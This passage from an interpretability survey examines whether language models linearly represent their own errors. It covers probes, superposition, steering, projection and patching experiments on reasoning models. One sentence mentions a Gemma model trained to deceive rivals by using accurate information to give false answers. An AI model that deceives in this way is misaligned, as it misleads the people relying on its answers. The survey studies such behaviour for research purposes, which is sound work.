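The survey adopts Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong and a weak version of the claim that networks represent features as directions. In the strong version, this holds for all the features a network uses, so a single counterexample refutes it. In the weak version, it holds for some features, which is hard to refute because defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them. The weak version also gives no reason to expect errors to be among those features.

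Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three other versions, which differ in what "linear representation" means. The table adds what each would mean for errors.

| Version | Example with words | What it would mean for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace | The difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to that between "woman" and "man" | Making a step wrong shifts the hidden state in the same direction in every problem |
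| Measurement | A linear probe predicts whether the output will be French or English | A linear probe predicts the error label |
| Intervention | Adding a vector changes the output from English to French and leaves other concepts alone | Adding a vector makes the model treat a correct step as wrong and changes nothing else |

The three versions are connected in the last layer because of how a model chooses its next word. Let λ be the final hidden state and γ(y) the vector that the output matrix holds for word *y*. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

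log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The log-odds are therefore a weighted sum of the coordinates of λ, with the difference between the word vectors as weights. If the differences for all male–female pairs point the same way, that one direction measures the concept for every pair. Park and colleagues also prove that intervening along a matching direction changes the probability of the target concept but not of concepts that can vary independently of it. The two directions generally differ. Park and colleagues get the second by multiplying the first by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

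"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether Llama 2 7B represents 27 concepts as directions. For 26 of them, word pairs that differ in the concept lined up with its direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Moving the final hidden state of "Long live the" along the male–female direction made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

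This theory does not cover error probes because it uses the formula for the next word, which applies only to the last layer. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, but Goel and colleagues' best last-token probes were around the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues note that studies usually find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers, and they list the mismatch with the theory as an open problem.

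The second reason is that the method needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. Error has none either, since "16" is wrong after "3 × 5 =" and right after "4 × 4 =". A researcher could ask the model for a verdict and use "Yes" and "No" as the pair, but the resulting direction would measure which verdict the model is about to give, whether or not that verdict is right.

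### Features that need more than one direction

The best-known counterexample to the strong version comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. A circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction represents the day.

To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then moved the hidden state at the word "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in that state with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the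 prediction towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did.

A linear probe could easily miss this structure. The seven days form the corners of a polygon, and a straight line can cut off any one corner, so "Monday or not" is linearly separable. If the circle has a radius of 1 and the days are evenly spaced, projecting each day onto the direction that points at Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative scores for the other days. A researcher with only this probe might report a "Monday feature", although Monday is one position in a larger feature.

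Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in a broader sense, since it lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace. The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists other kinds of counterexamples. Recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, and researchers found a linear form for the relation between countries and their capitals but not for the relation between companies and their CEOs. Countries and their capitals appear together in the training data much more often than companies and their CEOs do.

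Separating errors from correct answers may also take more than one direction, or more than one threshold along a direction. Suppose a model encodes the stated answer minus the right one, so that an answer that is too low by one is encoded as −1, a correct answer as 0 and an answer that is too high by one as 1. The wrong answers then lie on both sides of the correct ones, so no single threshold separates them, and if both errors are equally common, the wrong and correct answers have the same mean. A probe trained to separate correct answers from ones that are too high would succeed, but it might then rank answers that are too low as more correct than the correct ones. All the near misses that Goel and colleagues planted were too high by one, so their experiment does not rule this out.

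### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose making the hypothesis testable by stating it for one feature at a time. The researcher fixes the model, layer, dataset, definition of the feature, loss and a tolerance ε. The model linearly represents the feature at that layer and on that dataset if some choice of weights and a constant keeps the average loss at or below ε. For example, a claim about errors might be that a linear function at the last token of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B misclassifies at most 5% of contexts from Goel and colleagues' templates. The claim covers only those templates, so new contexts from them could refute it, but a failure on geography questions could not.

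Whether a label is linearly represented within a tolerance ε depends on the loss. In the example with states 1 to 4, if the loss counts wrong labels after thresholding the score, the label is linearly represented even with ε = 0. If the loss is the squared difference between score and label, the best line has an average loss of 0.05, so the label is linearly represented only if ε is at least 0.05.

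The definition makes the claim testable partly by requiring little. It requires only a good readout, not a consistent effect of the error, so the two problems with nearly opposite shifts would satisfy it. In this respect it is linear decodability with an explicit tolerance. Lee and colleagues treat it as a separate claim that the model uses the representation, which requires that a specified change to the representation produce the corresponding change in the model's output.

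### Superposition

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need to keep track of far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models solve this problem by giving features directions that are almost perpendicular. The hidden state is then a sum

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. The cost, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes it, is some interference between features.

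For example, suppose three features in a plane have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a probe along the second direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. If only the second and third are active, each with strength 1, the hidden state is (−1, 0), so a probe along the first direction gives −1 even though the first feature is absent.

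Interference is weaker in a large space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If an error feature with strength 1 shares the hidden state with 100 other active features of the same strength, the others together typically shift its score by about 0.16, since many of their contributions cancel. With 1,000 active features, the shift is about 0.5. So even a probe along the exact error direction would respond to other features, and its score could change with topic or style when the error feature does not.

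A probe trained on several tasks can also add separate error directions together, as Azizian and colleagues' joint probe may have done. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the individual directions. These networks express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

The directions that a sparse autoencoder finds are not always features either, because it can split one feature into several directions. Engels and colleagues recovered the circle of weekdays only by grouping several of the autoencoder's directions that lay close together. A probe can have the opposite problem and merge several features into one direction.

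### The discriminant and the mean difference

Even if an error shifts every hidden state by the same vector, the weights of the best probe may point elsewhere. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states around the average for their label. A probe with weights w moves the average score by w·Δμ between the two labels, and the variance of its scores within each label is wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the first large compared with the second, so it should maximise

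J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

At the maximum the gradient is zero, which gives

Σw = [(wᵀΣw) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ.

The expression in square brackets is a number, so it affects only the length of w. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ shows that w points along Σ⁻¹Δμ, the LDA direction that Bhandari and colleagues used. This direction is the same as that of Δμ only in special cases, such as when all coordinates vary independently and by the same amount.

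Suppose there are two coordinates, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and an error raises the average of the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged:

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], Δμ = (1, 0).

Then Σ⁻¹Δμ is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second coordinate's average does not change with the error, but the probe gives it almost as much weight as the first because the two coordinates share most of their noise. If both rise with the length of the text, for instance, subtracting the second removes most of the effect of length and leaves the effect of the error.

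When the scores for each label follow a normal distribution with the same variance, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is w·Δμ divided by their shared standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Changing the direction from Δμ to (1, −0.9) reduces the variance to 0.19, which raises d from 1 to 2.29 and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

A large weight in a probe is therefore not evidence that its coordinate carries information about errors by itself. The same is true of a layer's large contribution when researchers split a probe's score by layer. A layer that writes only to the second coordinate could contribute a lot to the score while supplying only a correction for noise.

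The directions also have different effects when added to a hidden state. The two coordinates usually stay close together, and the standard deviation of the gap between them is 0.45. An error widens the gap by 1 on average, but adding (1, −0.9) widens it by 1.9, which could produce a state unlike any the model normally computes.

Researchers can recover the mean difference from the discriminant by multiplying its weights by Σ. In the example, Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along Δμ. The weights of other probes may point in a different direction from the discriminant's. Logistic regression has the same ideal direction as the discriminant if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. But with fewer examples than coordinates and almost no penalty on the weights, it approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

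Probe weights and shifts also change in opposite ways when the coordinates change, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) describe in general terms in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Standardising the hidden states before fitting a probe is an example. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 10. If the probe weights and the mean difference are both (1, 1) in standardised units, then in the original units the weights are (1, 0.1) and the mean difference is (1, 10). Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.2, although the probe gives every example the same score. A researcher who adds a probe's weights to the hidden states without considering the units may therefore push them in a direction almost unrelated to the mean difference.

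Finally, a probe can pick up other concepts that correlate with the label. Park and colleagues give the example of a probe for French trained on data in which the French texts are disproportionately about men, so part of the probe's direction could represent gender. Similarly, part of an error probe's direction could represent difficulty.

### The best direction for probing and for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much the difference matters in practice. They used a family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the mean difference:

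w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here λ is a number that controls how much the covariance counts, and I is the identity matrix. In the two-coordinate example, w is proportional to (1, −0.9) when λ is 0, to (1, −0.45) when λ is 1 and to (1, −0.08) when λ is 10. The paper expresses λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate.

They tested two concepts, the truth of answers to TruthfulQA questions and the sentiment of Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts. For steering, they added the direction to the hidden states and measured how much the model's preference shifted towards true answers or positive words. Stronger steering has a larger effect on everything, so they set the strength for each direction to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

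For each purpose, the table gives the range of λ that produces results within one standard error of the best. The last column compares steering at λ = τ with steering along the mean difference.

| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% |
| Truth, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% |
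| Truth, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% |

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference in all six cases. In a wider test at ten depths, the same pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This count allows ties, so the gap may not be clear in all 59.

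Much of the result can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the language model's behaviour. Towards the probing end of the family, the cosine between the push and Δμ was only 0.25 to 0.46, so under this assumption most of the push had no effect. Predictions based on the assumption had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects along the family.

The best direction for steering is less clear. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one set of reviews had 27% to 56% more effect on another set than the mean difference did. When the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

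Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Mean differences and probes convert differently, so they used one map for the mean difference and the transpose of the reverse map for the probe. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's AUROC above chance. The mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, a lower share than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons. Imperfect maps may account for part of the loss, and the two shares are not strictly comparable because one measures AUROC and the other measures a steering effect.

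These results concern directions computed from averages and covariances, not probes trained by logistic regression. The truth labels apply to answers supplied by the dataset, so the experiment does not locate a direction for the model's own mistakes. The experiment still shows that a failure to steer with a probe's weights is weak evidence that a model does not use the property, because the mean difference, or a direction near it, might have steered the model.

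### When a state represents an error

Philosophers have asked what makes an internal state a representation rather than a mere correlate of something. Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for language models. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes these criteria and partly rejects them.

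The information criterion is easy for an error signal to meet. Harding and Yetman both measure information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A detector that is right 90% of the time on balanced examples provides about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. But hidden states that merely store a wrong equation also carry this information, so meeting the criterion does not mean that the model has detected the error.

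Under the use criterion, whether a model represents an error can depend on the task. Llama-3.2-3B judged most planted errors correctly when Bertolazzi and colleagues had it assess short solutions, but it expressed no doubt when Goel and colleagues had it continue from a wrong step. On Harding's account, the model could represent the error for the first task but not for the second. Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, and it would be odd to say the owner has a different map for each trip.

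The misrepresentation criterion requires that the model be able to represent an error where there is none. A false alarm from a probe is not enough to show this, because the probe may have a badly chosen threshold or respond to another feature. Suppose the model processes "3 × 5 = 15", enters the state that normally accompanies errors, and because of that state recomputes the product or labels the step wrong. It would then be treating a correct step as an error, which is a good reason to say that it has misrepresented the step.

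To apply the criterion, researchers must also specify what the state represents. Suppose a state responds to every unusually large number, including some that are correct. Its responses to the correct numbers are misrepresentations if it represents "error", but not if it represents "unusual number". A probe's AUROC cannot show which description is right, because that depends on what the rest of the model does with the state, for example whether it rechecks the calculation or only becomes less certain about the next digit.

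In the evidence so far, the closest cases to misrepresentation of an error are the right answers that models rejected in Lu's experiment. The hidden state already carried some information about the verdict before the model gave it, including for these answers. These cases would count as misrepresentation if that information helped produce the verdict, but Lu's probes alone cannot show that it did.

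Forecasts are harder to classify. If a model's state before it answers represents a 70% chance of failure, a correct answer does not make that forecast false, since three in ten such answers should be correct. Only a large set of answers could show that the forecasts are too high or too low.

Harding requires that a representation be capable of misrepresenting, because accurate representations should explain success and inaccurate ones failure. Yetman disagrees with this requirement because success or failure also depends on how the system uses the representation. A driver who consistently holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, and one whose map is right only about the highways will do well on the highways.

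The Gemma model that Jayabahu trained to deceive rivals had to use accurate information about the secret bit to give false answers reliably. An accurate error signal could likewise make a model's answers worse. If false statements tend to appear together in the training text, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' account, a model that detects one falsehood may predict more and write another.

In place of Harding's criteria, Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature, without claiming that all four are necessary. For an error signal, they would be as follows:

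- The state carries information about errors.
- The model can make its behaviour depend on this information in a way that fits its content, for example by rechecking a step.
- Using the information enables error-related behaviour that survives small changes in wording or numbers.
- The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

A linear probe with good controls can establish the first condition. It also gives some reason to expect the second, since a neuron in the next layer could compute a similar weighted sum. The third requires evidence about what the model does when it encounters an error. Goel and colleagues' experiment provides little such evidence, because the model's replies expressed no doubt.

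The fourth condition keeps the account from counting every correlation as a representation. Yetman's map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because its owner does not rely on it for anything to do with ink. Similarly, a direction that predicts errors only because wrong solutions tend to be long carries information about errors, but changing it might affect only how the model handles length.

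## Whether the model uses the error direction

Yetman's last condition is that a state must help cause behaviour. Testing this requires experiments that change the model's hidden states. If a model uses an error signal to correct itself, removing the signal should make it miss more of its mistakes. Adding the signal where there is no mistake should make the model recheck its work.

### Four ways to change a hidden state

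Let v be a unit vector, such as a probe's direction or the mean difference divided by its length. Steering adds a multiple of v to the hidden state while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv.

Projection removes the state's component along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the component h·v is 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the component to 5. Projecting out v gives (0.8, −0.6), which reduces it to 0. Researchers can also clamp the component to a chosen value *c* by adding (c − h·v)v to h.

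Projecting out one direction may leave others from which a linear probe can decode the property. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers try to remove all the information a linear probe could use to decode the property, then check whether the model's predictions change. They remove the information by iterative nullspace projection, which Jiang (2026) describes in *Refit the Probe*. They fit a probe, project out its direction, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance.

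LEACE, a method from 2023, needs only one step. For a yes-or-no label, its formula comes to

h′ = h − [Δμ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (Δμ·Σ⁻¹Δμ)] Δμ,

where μ is the average hidden state, Δμ the mean difference and Σ the covariance matrix. The expression in square brackets is a score along the discriminant's direction, and the formula subtracts that multiple of the mean difference. Both classes then have the same average, which leaves a logistic probe on the same data nothing to use.

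Projecting out the mean difference also makes the averages equal, but it changes the states more than LEACE does. In the earlier example, an error shifts only the first of two coordinates, which have a correlation of 0.9. If the average state is zero, projection sets the first coordinate to zero in every state. LEACE replaces it with 0.9 times the second coordinate, which preserves the variation the two share.

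Patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another, for example from a text with an error into the same text without it. If g is the state at the same position in the other run, researchers can replace h with g entirely, or copy only the component along one direction:

h′ = h + (g·v − h·v)v.

They then measure how much of the difference between the two runs' outputs the patch reproduces.

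| Test | What a positive result supports | What else could explain a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moving the state along v can change behaviour | The wrong direction, layer, token or strength |
| Projecting out one direction | Behaviour depends on the component along v | The same information survives in other directions |
| Erasing all linear information | Behaviour depends on something in what was removed | A nonlinear copy, or a copy at another token |
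| Patching a whole state | Something in the state affects behaviour | Other tokens carry the same information |
| Patching one component | The difference along v affects behaviour | The difference lies mostly along other directions |

Steering along a direction can change the model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output through a pathway that is usually dormant. Any large enough change to a hidden state will also disturb the model, so researchers need to repeat the test with changes of the same size in random directions. When they remove directions, the random ones should also account for as much of the variation in the hidden states as the ones being tested, because removing a direction along which the states hardly vary changes almost nothing.

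Comparison with random directions doesn't show whether an intervention has changed something other than the intended behaviour. Researchers can control for this, as Sadeghi and Becker did, by setting each direction's strength so that a chosen side effect is the same size for every direction.

### Interventions that change behaviour

In an informal weekend project in 2025, a researcher looked for an error direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that usually begins its corrections with a word such as "Wait". The researcher had the model solve problems from the MATH dataset, cut each solution off about halfway, at the end of a sentence or line, and made a copy with the last number changed. The researcher then measured how much this change raised the model's scores for tokens that typically start a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually".

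The researcher kept roughly 21,000 of about 49,000 pairs, those in which these scores rose by more than 3 on average. A rise of 3 multiplies a token's odds by about 20 if the other scores stay the same. Copying the whole hidden state from the corrupted run into the clean one at layer 20 reproduced most of the rise, and so did copying only the component along the mean difference at that layer.

The researcher then clamped this component while the model wrote. Setting it to the value typical of corrupted text made the model correct itself when there was nothing to correct, and setting it to the value typical of clean text made the model ignore mistakes, including a statement that the capital of France is Tokyo. The direction partly overlaps with the output vectors for words like "Wait", so adding it directly raises those words' scores, but most of the effect went through later layers.

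These results support both predictions, but the behaviour tested is whether the model corrects itself or continues, not whether it reaches the right answer. The researcher also kept only pairs in which the changed number made a correction much more likely, and computed the direction at the token just before the correction would begin, so a direction for "about to write 'Wait'" would pass these tests just as well as a direction for "this is wrong".

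The best evidence against the reading that the direction only signals an upcoming correction comes from solutions in which the researcher had not planted an error. The highest activation among those checked was on a clear error that the model did not correct. In one planted example, the component was also higher at the wrong number, before a correction could start. But these are single examples. The researcher had not measured how often the direction responds to correct steps or misses wrong ones, or checked whether the signal has more than one dimension. Clamping the component to high values sometimes made the model interrupt itself ungrammatically, and the write-up includes no comparison with random directions.

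Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of the reasoning of four models. The three DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors in grade-school problems. But in 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion and they then gave the right final answer anyway.

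The researchers took the mean difference between the hidden states of such recoveries and those of ordinary correct solutions, over the tokens of the final answer. They report that adding this "critique vector" made the models better at finding mistakes and raised their final accuracy, and that subtracting it made them worse. The vector probably contains more than error detection, because only the recovered answers follow reasoning that contradicts them. Phan and colleagues checked whether it merely reflects the corrupted text, and found that hidden states also differ between recovered and unrecovered cases.

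Side effects matter more in *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025), which studies contextual hallucination, where a statement contradicts a source text or adds something the source doesn't support. A separate "observer" model processes the source and a continuation, and a linear probe classifies the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. The probe's F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.97 to 0.99 on news summaries and 0.75 on stories with a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut.

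O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the direction has a causal effect on hallucination. They trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, then added the probe's direction once, at the start of generation, when the same model summarised news articles. They generated 128 summaries at each strength of the added direction and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each contained a hallucination.

| Strength | Summaries with a hallucination | Repetition rate |
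|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | below 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

Steering against hallucination produced mostly repetitive text. A summary that keeps repeating itself or its source has less room for invented details, so the direction might control repetition and affect hallucination only as a result. The researchers also searched a large text collection and found that the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were consistently repetitive, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would compare this direction with others at strengths that produce the same amount of repetition. The result is evidence, as O'Neill and colleagues say, that the direction has a causal effect, but it doesn't establish which property the direction controls.

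### Interventions that fail to improve answers

Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their own error signal, which their probe detected with an AUROC of up to 0.95. They tried to use the signal in four ways, judged that all four had failed, and called the signal "diagnostic, not causal".

Two of the four leave the hidden states unchanged, so they do not test causation in this sense. In one, the probe picked the best of several sampled solutions. With 12 samples from Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's picks were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random picks and 75% for a majority vote. In the other, the model tried again when the probe flagged a likely error, but this did not improve accuracy. Even when the researchers asked for a retry only on solutions that were wrong, accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The model evidently could not fix most of its mistakes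 when told to look for them, so a perfect error signal would not have helped much.

The third intervention subtracts part of the probe's direction:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v.

An intervention of strength α multiplies the component along v by 1 − α. A strength of 1 removes the component, and a strength of 8 multiplies it by −7, so states with positive and negative components move in opposite directions. High strengths therefore do not push every state towards "correct". Accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56% for the 3B model and from 60% to at most 64% for the 7B model. At a strength of 8, the 3B model's accuracy fell to 47%.

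Yuan and colleagues expected removing the direction to produce correct reasoning, which follows only if the signal causes the mistakes. If the model uses the signal to notice mistakes, removing it should leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it, so small gains are not evidence that the model ignores the signal. Yuan and colleagues also steered with the probe's weights, which often have less effect than the mean difference, and reported no comparison with random directions.

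The fourth intervention is patching, which they call the strongest test. They took problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
| Average the two states | 0% | 7% |
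| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Replacing a whole state changes far more than the error signal. The state also encodes the current word, the numbers being used and the position in the argument, and the new attempt may be at a different point in the solution. Averaging two such states can produce a state that matches neither text, which would explain why averaging did more damage than full replacement. The collapse shows that the two solutions' states are not interchangeable, but it provides little evidence about any single direction in them.

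The last two rows do test the error direction, and the 7B model improved by 14 points. But its percentages match a set of only 15 problems, which would mean it went from five right answers to seven. If only two answers changed, both would be improvements by chance one time in four. The 3B model's figures match a set of 23 problems. These sets are too small to establish a gain or rule one out.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) is a much larger study of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical exam questions, with ten sampled solutions per question. Liu labels a wrong solution "overthinking" if at least 60% of the samples for that question were right. The model can usually find the answer in these cases, so an intervention has a realistic chance of helping.

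The signal that Liu tried to use was weak. A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong solutions with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common label, and it caught only 34% of the overthinking cases. The abstract describes 71.6% as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, but the results section gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

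Liu tested 29 steering configurations on up to 1,273 new questions, varying the kind of direction, the number of layers and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with vectors specific to each kind of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.8 to +2.4). Pushing the states along the general direction from incorrect to correct solutions lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the conditions where Liu counted them, so the interventions were not simply too weak. The same code also steered the model's refusals, which makes a programming fault unlikely.

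Projecting out the mean difference for overthinking lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, making 177 correct answers wrong and 131 wrong answers correct. Projecting out each of ten random directions instead raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Liu concludes that the overthinking direction is entangled with the computation the model needs for the task, and acknowledges that the direction itself might be necessary for correct reasoning. Under either explanation, removing the direction disrupts the model's computation, but the model does not necessarily use it as an error signal.

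This control is weaker than it seems because, with only ten random directions, even a result worse than all of them has a permutation p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions also tends to carry less variation than a mean difference, so projecting it out disturbs the model less. A second version of the erasure, which accounts for the covariance, reduced accuracy by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points. Liu calls the method LEACE in the code, but according to a footnote, the actual LEACE formula remains untested.

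In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) avoided the uncertainty about labels by training their own small model (3 million parameters) on a number puzzle called ChainSearch. The model gets six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, it can compute 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425. The model writes out each move and can write "BACK" to undo one. After each move, a program can determine exactly whether the target is still reachable.

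By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then steered the model with probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. Among 256 new problems, steering selected attention heads with mean differences corrected at most five answers and made four correct ones wrong, and the optimised vectors corrected five and made three wrong. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions corrected three and made seven wrong. Steering the model more often changed more answers, but mainly for the worse.

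So few changes cannot rule out a small benefit. But the optimised vectors failed, which suggests a limit that has little to do with error signals. A fixed vector is the same for every puzzle, so it contains no information about which move to make. It could make the model go back more often, but it could not specify that the next move should be to multiply 10 by 50.

### Rechecking and being right

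The positive and negative results conflict less once we separate the outcomes the experiments measured. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiment, steering changed whether the model started a correction, whereas Yuan and colleagues, Liu, and Nwadike and colleagues mainly looked for more correct answers. A model could reliably use an error signal to start corrections and still gain almost no accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and steering makes it recheck all of them. If rechecking fixes 10% of the wrong answers and breaks 5% of the right ones, it fixes four and breaks three, so accuracy rises by only one point. The 10% figure is reasonable, since the best prompts Sun and colleagues tried fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps their detector flagged.

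Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, measured the two outcomes separately in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. In 84% to 89% of their solutions, the models proposed only one distinct answer. Yet they proposed answers about six to ten times on average before stopping, so most rechecks only confirmed the answer the model already had.

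After each proposed answer, the researchers appended a sentence asking for a confidence rating, and they took the mean difference between hidden states with high and low ratings as a confidence direction. Subtracting this direction right after a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. When the researchers steered continuously towards confidence, starting at a proposed answer in the middle of a solution, the models proposed about four fewer answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average. Steering away from confidence added almost five proposed answers and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy fell little in either case.

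This direction represents the model's stated confidence, not an error signal, but it shows that rechecking can change a lot with little effect on accuracy. A direction fitted to whether the model stopped or continued also controlled backtracking but had little effect on the confidence ratings. The two directions are therefore not interchangeable, even though they affect the next word about equally.

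Accuracy should improve when the model can fix the mistakes it notices. This may be why Phan and colleagues report a gain. They planted simple slips in problems the models could otherwise solve, and the models often recovered without steering. Models find it harder to recover from their own mistakes. When DeepSeek-R1-8B reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on a grade-school problem with no planted error, it gave the right final answer only about one time in nine.

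The choice of model probably matters too. The DeepSeek-R1 model often writes "Wait" and starts again, a behaviour that an error signal could trigger. Yuan and colleagues intervened on ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which may not do this. They also trained a probe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model from the weekend project, and concluded that its training does not close the gap between diagnosis and control, but they report no intervention on it. Steering that model with both directions and recording corrections as well as accuracy would provide a direct comparison.

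*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether a probe direction affects how a model handles an error, which it can bypass, correct or carry through to the answer. Across 11,556 generations at many strengths, the direction had no more effect than four random directions. In cases where the model bypassed the error, none of 726 attempts changed the response, so the true rate of change in those cases is probably below 0.41%. But the study had only 66 self-correction cases per strength, which the paper describes as too few. The self-correction cases are the most similar to those in the DeepSeek-R1 project, so the two results need not conflict.

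### Checking what an ablation removed

Jiang argues that projecting out a probe's direction usually isn't a direct test of whether the model needs the signal, because the signal is still there afterwards. Suppose a hidden state stores the same label *y* twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can recover the label perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs the label.

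Jiang tested this on small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether a sequence so far contains an odd number of ones. The networks included transformers and several recurrent designs. In nearly every case, a probe refitted after the projection was about as accurate as the original. For one network, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the projection and 98.8% after.

Iterative nullspace projection gave very different results. Jiang expresses the damage as a share of the accuracy above chance that the network loses:

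(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

On two of the three tasks, projecting out a single direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set of directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. A researcher who tested only one direction would have concluded that the networks did not use the information.

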